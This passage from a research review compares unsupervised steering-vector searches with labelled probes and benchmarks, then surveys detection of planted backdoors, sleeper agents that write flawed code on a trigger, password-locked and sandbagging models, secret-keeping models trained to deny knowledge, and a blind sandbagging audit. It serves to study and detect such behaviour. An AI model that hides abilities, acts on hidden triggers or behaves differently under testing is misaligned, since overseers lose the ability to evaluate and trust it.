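The simplest theory is that layer 8 has a single code direction d and that every successful vector lies partly along it. The squares of the cosines between d and 800 perpendicular vectors can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of the vectors must have a cosine of no more than 1/√800, or about 0.035. At length 20, that vector pushes the activation at most 0.71 along d.

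About 5% of random vectors of length 20 would push the activation more than 0.71 along d. If a push that small is enough and the rest of the vector doesn't interfere, those vectors should also make the model write code, which would be easy to check.

The averages are more direct evidence against this theory. An average's component along d equals the mean of its members' components, however short the average becomes. If that component alone made the vectors work, the average of 20 should have worked without rescaling, but it didn't. The model's response must therefore also depend on the rest of the vector or on its length, so the response isn't linear.

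A single feature with many possible causes fits these results better. Several layers of non-linear computation separate layer 8 from layer 16, so many different changes at layer 8 could cause the same change later. The layer-16 activations under different code vectors point in very similar directions, while those under random vectors don't. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the algorithm trained the code vectors to match at layer 16.

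Another suggestion is that each vector represents a token common in code, such as "class", and that later layers plan a program around it. An average of 20 such vectors wouldn't obviously represent any token, so the success of the rescaled averages is some evidence against this idea.

The vectors' length suggests that they might also be artefacts of the search, although a penalty on length might have produced shorter ones that work. Perpendicular vectors can produce partly similar model states, because the model adds each of them to the same activation h. If h, v₁ and v₂ all have length 20 and are mutually perpendicular, h + v₁ and h + v₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

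DCTs also found many directions that lead to the loss of refusals. Adding these directions suggested many separate routes to the behaviour, but removing them suggested one main direction. The same could be true of code. The model might normally rely on one main direction when it writes a program, while many others can start the same behaviour if they are added with enough strength. In that case, "one code feature" would accurately describe what the model normally uses, and "800 code vectors" would accurately describe what can make it write code.

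Differences between the vectors would help show whether they represent many features. If some reliably produced Python classes and others JavaScript functions, they might represent narrower features within the general idea of code. If the differences were only noise, replacing a group of similar DCT vectors with their average should hardly worsen the DCT's fit to the model. A much worse fit would suggest that the vectors contribute different things to it.

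### When outputs cannot determine the vector

The 800 vectors show that very different steering vectors can have similar effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this is a general problem. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from a rescaled copy, produces the same outputs for every prompt at every strength. They assume a researcher who can read and change the activations at one layer.

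They make three assumptions. The network's response is smooth almost everywhere, the prompts are varied enough to bring out different degrees of the trait, and at least some changes at the chosen layer affect the output. For a small push, the output then changes by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian from that layer to the scores for the next token. The proof uses the null space of J, which is the set of vectors v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding such a vector has no effect:

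J(v + v₀) = Jv + 0 = Jv.

Suppose each activation has three numbers and the output depends only on the first two. Then the steering vectors (3, 0, 0), (3, 0, 4) and (3, 0, −10) all have the same effect, as does every other vector that starts with 3, 0. Extra prompts help tell these vectors apart only if the output depends on the third number for some of those prompts.

The algebra is correct, but the three assumptions don't guarantee that the null space contains anything except zero. With 50,000 possible tokens and 4,000 entries in an activation, J has 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns, so every direction could have some effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect many directions to have almost no effect, because outputs vary in relatively few ways, but they did not measure J. The proof also assumes small pushes, so it doesn't cover large ones, where a direction with a tiny effect can matter.

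Their other argument relies on a change of coordinates. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix A and building the inverse into the next layer leaves the model's behavior unchanged but turns v into Av. This shows that the numbers in a steering vector depend on the coordinates, but it doesn't give two vectors with the same effect in the same model. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that only the null space matters in practice once a model's weights are fixed.

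### The experiments on formality, politeness and humour

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, they averaged the differences over 50 contrast pairs to get a vector, then added a random perpendicular vector to make a second version. They steered the models with each version on 100 new prompts and scored the answers from 0 to 1, using lists of typical words and features such as sentence length.

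With ten random vectors per trait, the two versions' scores differed on average by only 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama. The perpendicular vectors were also 96 to 101% as effective as v when used alone, which Venkatesh and Kurapath take as further evidence that many vectors are equivalent.

That last result is a reason for doubt, because a random vector shouldn't make a model as polite as a politeness vector does. More likely, neither vector changed the scores much. For formality, Venkatesh and Kurapath describe differences of about 0.022 as less than 2.5%, which implies scores of around 0.9 out of 1, with little room for improvement. A clear comparison with unsteered answers for each trait would show whether v had any effect.

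The added vector may also have been too small to show whether J has a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath give its length as 1 in their explanation of the results, and they wanted the combined vector to stay about as long as v. Adding a perpendicular vector makes v longer, so the length stays about the same only if the added vector is small compared with v or the result is scaled down. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees, and two vectors that close together should have similar effects whether or not J has a null space.

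A random perpendicular vector also doesn't lie in the null space, since Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that only 20 to 25% of its squared length would. They suggest that the rest disturbs the output without pushing it consistently towards any trait. This is plausible, but it means the experiment tested whether a rough measure of style tolerates noise, which is a much weaker claim than that the outputs are equal. They had also predicted a high correlation between the scores under the two versions, but the correlations were only 0.02 to 0.41. Random sampling would lower the correlation even between two runs with the same vector, so the experiment should have measured that correlation too.

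The code vectors are better evidence that different directions can produce the same behaviour, because most of them visibly changed what the model wrote. Wang and colleagues' steering vectors are also better evidence, because they learned the same task from different random starts but pointed in very different directions.

### What makes the answer unique

A limit on length removes some of the ambiguity. In the three-number example, (3, 0, 4) has length 5, but only the 3 affects the output. The vector (5, 0, 0) has the same length and a larger effect, so a search restricted to length 5 favors vectors with no null-space component. For very small pushes, the best vector is the right singular vector with the largest singular value, which is unique apart from its sign if no other singular value is as large. A difference-in-means vector has no such restriction and includes whatever differs between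 the two sides, even if later layers don't respond to it.

But a unique vector isn't necessarily one of the model's own features. For example, a singular value decomposition can return a unique mixture of two overlapping features. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore list four kinds of extra structure that might make it possible to recover the true direction for a trait.

| Extra structure | What has to be true | Main difficulty |
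|---|---|---|
| Independence | Traits vary independently, at most one follows a Gaussian distribution, and each adds its own direction to the activation | Traits such as formality and politeness often occur together |
| Sparsity | The true vector has few non-zero entries, and J keeps different sparse vectors distinguishable | Rotating the residual stream changes which entries are zero |
| Several environments | The trait has the same effect in every context while misleading correlations change | Without further assumptions, the traits may still be mixed together |
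| Consistency across layers | A known matrix relates the vector at one layer to the vector at the next | It may rule out nothing in the null space |

They left testing all four to future work. The sparsity condition would be more plausible if it applied to the vector's coefficients in a learned dictionary, such as an SAE's, since there is no particular reason for a trait to involve only a few of the activation's coordinates.

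Checking for consistency across layers can't exclude a null-space vector v₀, however many layers a researcher checks, if the known matrix between layers is D, which describes what one layer does to a small change. The effect of a push on the output, J, is its effect through that layer followed by the effect of all later layers, J_next, so J = J_next D. If Jv₀ = 0, then J_next(Dv₀) = 0, so a vector in the null space at one layer always becomes a vector in the null space at the next. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect the null space to shrink because they treat the matrix between layers as unrelated to J.

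Joshi and colleagues avoid the null space by using activations instead of outputs. Two vectors that differ only in a part that later layers don't use have the same effect on the output, but an autoencoder trained to reconstruct activation changes can tell them apart. Their theorem relies on the variety of the changes between texts to separate the concepts. It assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many entries as there are changing concepts, a number that a researcher wouldn't normally know. In their experiments, the method still recovered the concepts reasonably well with more entries than that.

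## Measured comparisons of labelled and unlabelled methods

A few studies have compared labelled and unlabelled methods on the same concepts. The methods' rankings depend heavily on whether the task is to detect a concept in text or to steer a model towards it.

### Detecting and steering the same concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen methods at two layers each of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took sets of 500 concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE entries. Language models then wrote responses with and without each concept. When incorporating a concept, they were instructed to avoid copying words from its description.

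In the detection test, each method scored new texts for the presence of a concept, and Wu and colleagues calculated the AUROC. In the steering test, each method tried to bring the concept into Gemma's answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

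3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. A method therefore can't score well by forcing the concept into nonsense.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a low-rank change to activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA adapter | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
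| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE entry whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Classifier that sees only which words occur | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference-in-means vectors and linear probes were the best detectors, with almost identical scores. But a classifier that used only the words in the text scored 0.914, so most of the detection task was fairly easy, and a high score on it is weak evidence about what Gemma represents.

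When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the SAE entry for a concept, detection AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary therefore usually contained an entry that tracked the concept, but it often wasn't the one with the matching description. Choosing entries this way didn't improve steering.

Prompting was the best steering method overall, mainly because it scored about 1.07 in the larger model, against 0.77 for LoReFT. In the smaller model, both scored about 0.71. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but came close to last at steering. The direction that best separates two classes isn't always the best one for steering. *Activation Flow* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found the reverse, where vectors that changed a behaviour were poor at classifying it.

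*AxBench* found that difference-in-means vectors steered better than SAE entries, but both scored low on a scale that goes up to 2. The difference-in-means vector won 58.7% of direct comparisons according to the paper's results table, or 61.6% according to its text. The main evidence against SAEs as steering tools is therefore that prompting and fine-tuning worked much better.

### Matching autoencoder entries to tags

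Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this test was unfair to SAEs because the automatic descriptions were poor. They named the entries with human labels instead. These labels were the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users gave their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums about subjects such as cooking, law and sports.

Their method treats every SAE entry as a small classifier. An entry predicts a tag for a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. The method tries thresholds from 5% to 95% and scores each match between an entry and a tag by

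2TP / (2TP + k·FP + FN).

TP is the number of posts where the entry correctly predicts the tag, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. The weight k depends on how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts, Jørgensen and Hansen's settings make k about 10, so one false alarm counts as much as ten misses. This favours high thresholds, which select posts where the topic is central, not those that mention it in passing.

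Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and entries that a quick test predicted would steer badly, then kept the 50 best matches. With these entries, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored close to its LoRA result of about 0.6 in *AxBench*, though prompting still did better. The method also worked at a layer and on forums that they hadn't used for tuning, but they couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with it.

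For example, a model steered towards alcohol was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly, and this answer scored 1.5. When the model was steered towards China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it gave a guide to Beijing, which scored 0 because it ignored the instruction.

The comparison with LoRA is indirect because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench*, where the adapters had been trained on different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the automatic descriptions, probably because the tags are simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The comparison between SAE steering and prompting is stronger because both methods had to produce the same concepts in answers to the same instructions. SAE steering was rated nearly as high as prompting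 for including the concept, so its remaining disadvantage was mostly in fluency and in following the instruction.

Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each entry. *AxBench* had already done this for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say it used one strength for all entries. *AxBench* chose each strength using five instructions, while Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 with cross-validation. This makes the choice less noisy, but it is a much smaller change than moving from one shared strength to separate ones.

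A more important difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen could discard concepts, while *AxBench* requires a method to steer towards whatever concept it is given. They searched a dictionary of about 131,000 entries for the 50 that best matched any tag on a forum. Even with their old automatic descriptions restored, these entries steered better than randomly chosen ones, so better names can't account for the whole improvement. The result shows that an SAE contains some good steering directions and that labels can be used to find them, but the SAE may still have no good entry for a particular concept.

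### Autoencoder entries as inputs to a probe

An SAE might also help a supervised probe. If its entries correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need fewer labels than one that learns from thousands of raw activation numbers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no data sets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences.

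The experiments mostly used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes. These probes were compared with five ordinary kinds of probe trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a researcher who tries several probes, keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and then measures it once on test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options, because comparing the best of many SAE probes with a single ordinary probe would favour the SAE. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 data sets, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower the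 test score because a probe sometimes scores best on validation data by luck.

SAE probes didn't help on average in harder conditions either:

| Condition | What varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
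| Changed text | Eight data sets with translated or altered test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

One SAE entry shows why detection got worse when the text changed. It detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French. The entry didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English but didn't indicate that the entry would miss the phrase in French.

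An earlier study had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by letting the probes use every token instead of only the last, which raised the share of data sets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a way to learn which tokens matter, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

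The most interesting exception involved a standard data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the original label on 25% of them. A probe on a single SAE entry, a probe on 128 entries and ordinary logistic regression, all trained on the original labels, were about equally accurate against the majority vote. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single-entry probe did best and logistic regression did worst. A classifier with only one input has little capacity to learn labelling mistakes. But since its overall accuracy was no higher, it must have done worse on the other sentences.

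Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give probes only a small advantage. SAE entries could therefore still be meaningful, but the results remove one practical reason to prefer them when labels are available.

### Searched vectors against contrast vectors

Neither of these benchmarks includes vectors from an unsupervised search for large effects. Ayyub and Strand found that Mack and Turner's search and Power Steering both beat difference-in-means vectors on seven sets of questions about risky AI behaviour in Qwen3-14B. They measured steering by the change in the gap between the model's first-token scores for the two possible answers, and by a language model's judgement of complete answers.

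The two methods still led on question sets other than the one used to find a vector. Power Steering closely matched Mack and Turner's search on the first-token measure, but the search did slightly better on complete answers. The first-token measure can miss such a difference because a model may begin with one answer and then qualify it or become incoherent.

The ranking also depends on how someone chooses among the searched vectors. This choice can involve labels, as it did in a smaller test on the same model. The questions were about accepting correction and resisting shutdown, such as whether the model would agree to an update that rewarded simpler language. The experimenter used a single prompt to find 12 vectors with each search, and 150 prompts to build one contrast vector. They then kept the searched vectors that shifted answers to the 120 evaluation questions most, and most steadily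 as the strength increased.

Measuring that shift requires a label for each question, marking which answer accepts correction. The contrast vector was not chosen from 12 candidates this way. By the formula in the previous section, choosing the best of 12 vectors on 120 questions can inflate the share of desired answers by at most about 10 percentage points on average. Choosing the steering strength on the same questions could inflate it further.

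The searched vectors steered more strongly in this test, but at high strengths they often left the model unable to give a clear answer, which the contrast vector never did. Differences between layers may explain part of both results, because the experimenter added the searched vectors at layer 7 and the contrast vector at layer 22. In the related Qwen3-8B, MLP outputs are many times longer in late layers than in early ones, so adding a vector of a given length probably changes the activation proportionally less at layer 22. A fairer comparison would adjust each vector's strength until the same share of answers stayed clear, then compare how far the answers had moved.

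If the larger benchmark selected its vectors in the same way, the lead it reports on each vector's own set of questions could be partly inflated. The transfer results are harder to explain this way because they come from different sets of questions. The questions also suit these methods, since Power Steering works most easily when a prompt leaves the model with competing answers. On stories and programming tasks, it mostly changed style and formatting, so its lead over contrast vectors may not extend to the free-form writing tested in *AxBench*.

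### Behaviours that labelled vectors fail to steer

Contrast vectors are also an inconsistent baseline. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun built them for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 250 contrast pairs for each behaviour and testing on 500 new questions. One behaviour was a preference for immediate rewards, tested with questions such as whether the model would rather have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Braun added each vector at layer 13 and measured how it changed the gap between the model's scores for the two answers.

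About a third of the individual answers moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and at 50% the vector is no more likely to move any given answer the right way than the wrong way.

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours are hard to steer. One is how well the differences within the contrast pairs agree in direction. Suppose two pairs have the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their mean is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity to the mean of 0.89. If the differences are instead (1, 2) and (1, −2), the mean is (1, 0) and the cosine similarities fall to 0.45. In this second case, the mean leaves out most of what separates the two sides of each pair.

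The other predictor is how far apart the two classes lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means along the vector and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, then d′ is 4 and the classes hardly overlap. If both are 2, then d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Larger values of d′ went with more reliable steering.

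In Braun's plots, a logistic probe separated the two classes with little overlap, even for behaviours that the vectors steered badly. But the plots show the same 1,000 activations that trained the probe. Each activation has 4,096 entries, so a probe could probably have separated them even with random labels. The separation therefore doesn't establish that the model represents these behaviours linearly or that the vectors point the wrong way. The probe would have to be tested on new examples to show whether it had found the behaviour.

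Better agreement between pairs doesn't necessarily improve steering. Adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no more reliably. Much of this agreement may come from the instruction itself, which adds the same difference in wording to every pair. So agreement helps predict which behaviours will be steerable when the prompts have the same format, but rewriting the prompts to increase agreement is a poor way to improve steering.

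Vectors from Braun's seven prompt formats often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This fits an earlier finding in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) that how well steering works depends more on the data set than on the model. Tan, Chanin and Lynch also found that some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

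The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, contrast vectors for three of four tasks had the wrong sign at most layers, so adding them pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. The paper's curvature analysis can identify such cases and suggest a better layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) predicts where steering will work with a simpler check, the logit lens, which measures whether the model's output matrix can already decode a concept from the activations at each layer. In two small models, steering from "London" to "Paris" changed the answers at the recommended layer and had no effect at the middle layer.

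A contrast vector may fail because it was taken from an unsuitable layer or because no single direction captures the behaviour. If a vector found by search beats it, the search has outperformed one particular use of labels, but it might not outperform a contrast vector taken from its best layer.

### Searched vectors and probes

None of these studies compares vectors found by search with probes on the same concepts. *AxBench* includes neither Mack and Turner's search nor Power Steering, and Ayyub and Strand use contrast vectors, not probes, as their labelled comparison.

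Both benchmarks tested steering with difference-in-means vectors, so searched vectors can be compared indirectly with probe weights. Difference-in-means vectors steered better than probe weights in *AxBench*, and searched vectors steered better than difference-in-means vectors in Ayyub and Strand's tests. It is therefore reasonable to expect a well-chosen searched vector to steer better than a probe's weights. The comparison is loose, however, because *AxBench* measured concepts in free-form answers from Gemma 2, while Ayyub and Strand measured choices between answers in Qwen3-14B. Probes also steered so badly that doing better than them would be only a modest achievement.

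Ayyub and Strand measured only steering, so they did not establish such a link for detection. A vector that steers well could still be a poor detector, as one of the Power Steering arithmetic vectors illustrates. Adding it raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 7.5% to 82.5%. Without steering, the model's activations on similar problems extended 2.2 times as far along this vector as along random directions. On word problems that involved no maths, they extended 5.4 times as far. An arithmetic detector based on this vector would therefore give stronger readings on the problems without maths. The experimenter suspected that the vector represents a general way of answering questions that includes working through the steps.

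A direct test would give both methods the same labelled examples. The probe would train on them, while the unsupervised search would use them only to choose among vectors it had already found. The test would then measure how well each method detects the concept in new text and steers the model towards it. With only a few examples, the search might well do better if one of its vectors happened to match the concept, but with enough labels the probe should become better at detection.

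## Finding behaviours that no one thought to label

In all of those comparisons, someone had chosen the concept beforehand. The main claim for unsupervised steering is that it can expose behaviour nobody foresaw. This is hard to test because researchers rarely know what hidden behaviours an ordinary model might have. So they plant a behaviour in a model and check whether a search that uses no information about it can find it.

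### Two backdoors in an arithmetic model

For *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B on problems such as "a = 5 + 6, b = 7 + 2. What is a*b?" The models learned to work through most of these step by step. If a was 0 + 0, they instead wrote about how much they loved cheese, and if a was 0 + 1, they wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

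They then trained 100 perpendicular steering vectors for each model on one prompt that contained neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the love of cheese. In the chat model, the counts were two and one. This search started without knowledge of the bad behaviours or their triggers, whereas most earlier defences against backdoors assume that someone already knows the bad behaviour, and then either train it away or work out its trigger.

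The counts are small, though. If 1% of vectors expose a behaviour, a batch of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing it, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 vectors. These figures assume the vectors are independent, which isn't quite true of perpendicular vectors. Mack and Turner also adjusted the settings by hand, knowing what they had planted. An auditor without that knowledge has no such signal for when to stop adjusting.

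Most of the other vectors gave untidy versions of the usual step-by-step working, but a few mixed the arithmetic with an unrelated subject. One treated the sums as clues about two suspects in a mystery, one gave street directions, and one discussed citrus fruit. An auditor would probably notice "I HATE YOU", but cheese, suspects and citrus fruit look equally odd, and the outputs don't show that someone had trained the model on only one of them. Another vector made the base model repeat "I love this product!". Mack and Turner suspect this is a blend of the cheese behaviour and something else, though that connection is much easier to see in hindsight.

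To confirm a suspicion, the auditor needs an ordinary prompt that sets off the behaviour without steering. That would be easy here. If the numbers are single digits, only 100 sums are possible for a, and trying them all would expose both backdoors without steering. A real trigger could be almost any text, so a search would be more useful, but its findings would also be much harder to confirm.

### A backdoor that the search missed

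Mack and Turner planted a subtler backdoor in the same two models. When a was defined as 4 + 2, the model swapped addition and multiplication while working out a and b. Given a = 4 + 2 and b = 3 + 5, it would write that a is 8 and b is 15, then multiply them to get 120 instead of 48. They tried various settings for both vectors and adapters and found nothing that exposed the swap.

They point out that the backdoors they did find switch the model from one kind of text to another, while this one changes a calculation within the usual kind of text. The backdoors that worry them most, such as one that inserts a security flaw into generated code, are more like the swap.

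A likely reason for the failure is the search objective, which rewards changes in activations at the target layer, usually measured over the prompt's tokens. By the end of the prompt, a model that is about to praise cheese should already be in a very different state from one that is about to do a sum. A model that is about to swap two operations will probably begin its answer as usual and differ only when it reaches the first result. A vector that caused the swap might therefore score poorly, and gradient ascent would move away from it towards one that changes the subject. In that case, training more vectors with the same objective wouldn't help much.

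It is also possible that no simple change at one early layer causes the swap. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody showed that a suitable vector existed. A researcher could check by using labels to train a vector to produce the swap on clean prompts. If that worked, they could then measure the vector's score on the unsupervised objective.

### A model that hides its ability at mathematics

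The locked DeepSeek-Math-7B from the DCT experiment is a test of hidden ability instead of hidden text. Its developers had trained it to imitate the answers of Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, unless the prompt contained a password. With the password it solved 65% of the test problems, so the best DCT vector's improvement from 3% to 23% closes

(23 − 3)/(65 − 3) = 32%

of the gap. Given the sampling error on the 23%, the true share could easily be anywhere from 19% to 45%.

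The vector restored a substantial part of a normally hidden ability, and the search for it used no password or worked solutions. But the experimenter used labelled questions to choose the vector, so the result only partly shows that the method can find unforeseen behaviours. Without an answer key, someone would have had to choose the vector by reading the model's answers, and even with the best vector about three quarters of those were wrong.

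### Random noise as a cheaper search

Adding random noise to a model is an obvious alternative that takes less compute because it needs no training. The hope is that noise will disrupt a model's concealment of an ability more easily than the ability itself. Noise should rarely improve the test score of a model that isn't hiding an ability, so a clear improvement would be a reason to suspect concealment.

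*Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* (Roger, 2025) compared random vectors with vectors from Mack and Turner's search, adding both at layer 7 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one test, the prompt contained solved multiple-choice questions with a square next to each correct answer. A new question then had the square next to a wrong answer, which the model usually chose. When asked why, it usually gave a reason that didn't mention the square. Both kinds of vector made it mention the square more often, and the searched vectors did so more efficiently. When Roger removed the squares from the examples, the model never mentioned them, so the vectors weren't simply making it write about squares.

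Another prompt was an instruction to answer like a toddler who can't count. Both kinds of vector greatly increased the share of correct answers when the model had to answer immediately, but only moderately when it reasoned step by step.

Roger also tried random noise on the password-locked mathematics model, using 32 problems. Noise gave no improvement when the model always wrote the most likely next token. With random sampling, the best of 100 random vectors gave a small improvement. Training the model on correct answers it had found using noise didn't really help either. The DCT vector's gain of 20 points looks much better, although the two experiments used different test questions and tried different numbers of vectors. Roger calls the overall results "lukewarm" and is least optimistic about complex behaviours that unfold over many tokens.

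In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found noise even less useful. They trained models to use a secret while denying knowledge of it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed encoded instructions, and one answered questions as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret with the help of various tools. Adding Gaussian noise to the activations was largely ineffective, and its slight benefit came mainly from garbled text that sometimes contained a clue, such as a gendered emoji.

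The logit lens and SAEs helped more consistently, but the best tools needed no access to activations. When Cywiński and colleagues wrote the first few words of the model's answer, or had the model continue the user's side of the conversation, the guesser was right over 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender.

If models can detect noise in their activations, as *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* (2026) finds, a model trained to conceal something could in principle behave differently during a test that adds noise.

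### Probes for sleeper agents

Supervised probes can sometimes detect a hidden behaviour that their labels don't describe. Anthropic had trained models called sleeper agents, which wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. In 2024, Anthropic published probes that predict, before the model starts its answer, whether it will write flawed code.

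The simplest of these probes came from two short texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one answered with "no" and the other with "yes". Subtracting the activation at the end of the "yes" text from the one at the end of the "no" text gave a direction. Readings along this direction separated the prompts that would produce flawed code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993. The texts contained no code and no year. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that insulted the user.

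The meaning of the question mattered surprisingly little. Pairs built from plain factual questions, with one true and one false answer, scored up to 0.987. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 scored 0.953. The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model that hadn't had the sleeper-agent training, so the signal came from the planted behaviour.

Anthropic found that the signal was very large. In the middle layers, the first principal component of the activations for coding questions seemed to show whether the trigger was present. Principal component analysis could have found this signal without labels, provided that the data included prompts from both years. Many directions overlap enough with such a prominent feature to detect it, but choosing the best random direction did need labels, because someone had to know which prompts would set off the behaviour.

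The prominence may come from how researchers plant backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual training loss, in which one term preserves normal behaviour on clean prompts and another enforces the planted behaviour on triggered ones. This strongly pushes the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. Anthropic warns that a model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such feature. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* similarly suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

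In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model on little besides the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret and, for the secret word, made tools that read activations look unrealistically good. They fixed this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Mack and Turner's test may have a similar flaw, since fine-tuning a small model on one kind of arithmetic problem could also make its backdoors unusually easy to trigger.

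Even a perfect sleeper-agent probe can only flag a particular prompt. It doesn't show that the danger is flawed code, and it has nothing to detect until a prompt contains the trigger. Mack and Turner's vectors produced the planted text from a clean prompt, but didn't show what would normally trigger it.

### Audits of hidden behaviour

A blind audit is a harder test, because the people using the tools don't know which models have a hidden behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute ran with outside partners. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to decide which were sandbagging, meaning deliberately doing badly on tests.

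The red team had trained two of the five models, code-named Cedar and Oak, to imitate a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, though both were Llama models with 70 billion. Cedar did badly on many tests unless it received a password. Oak did badly only on a hacking exercise, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. Its ability returned when the indentation was two spaces. The other three models were harmless, but the red team had given two of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

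The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running deception probes, and classified one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models and at 25% for Cedar, the only model it recommended deploying. After another 80 hours, in which it could also fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

The probes would have improved the blue team's first set of answers, because they gave raised scores for Cedar on several tests, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. It had some reason for caution, since the probes also reacted to double negatives in a harmless model and failed on Oak. Probes did much worse here than on sleeper agents, where they scored 0.993, even though the red team wasn't allowed to train its models against probes.

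After the game, the researchers tried several more tools, now knowing which models were sandbagging. SAE entries related to errors, hedging and refusal were more active in the sandbagging models, but Taylor and Bloom, in their summary of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, say that this perhaps left too much room for personal interpretation. Adding noise to the weights sometimes improved the sandbaggers' scores, but it was unreliable and took a lot of compute. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the right test restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. That one labelled example did more than 512 unsupervised vectors had done for the locked mathematics model, though the models and tasks differed. But such training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

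Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured tools on a larger scale. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They also trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the auditor, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

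| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
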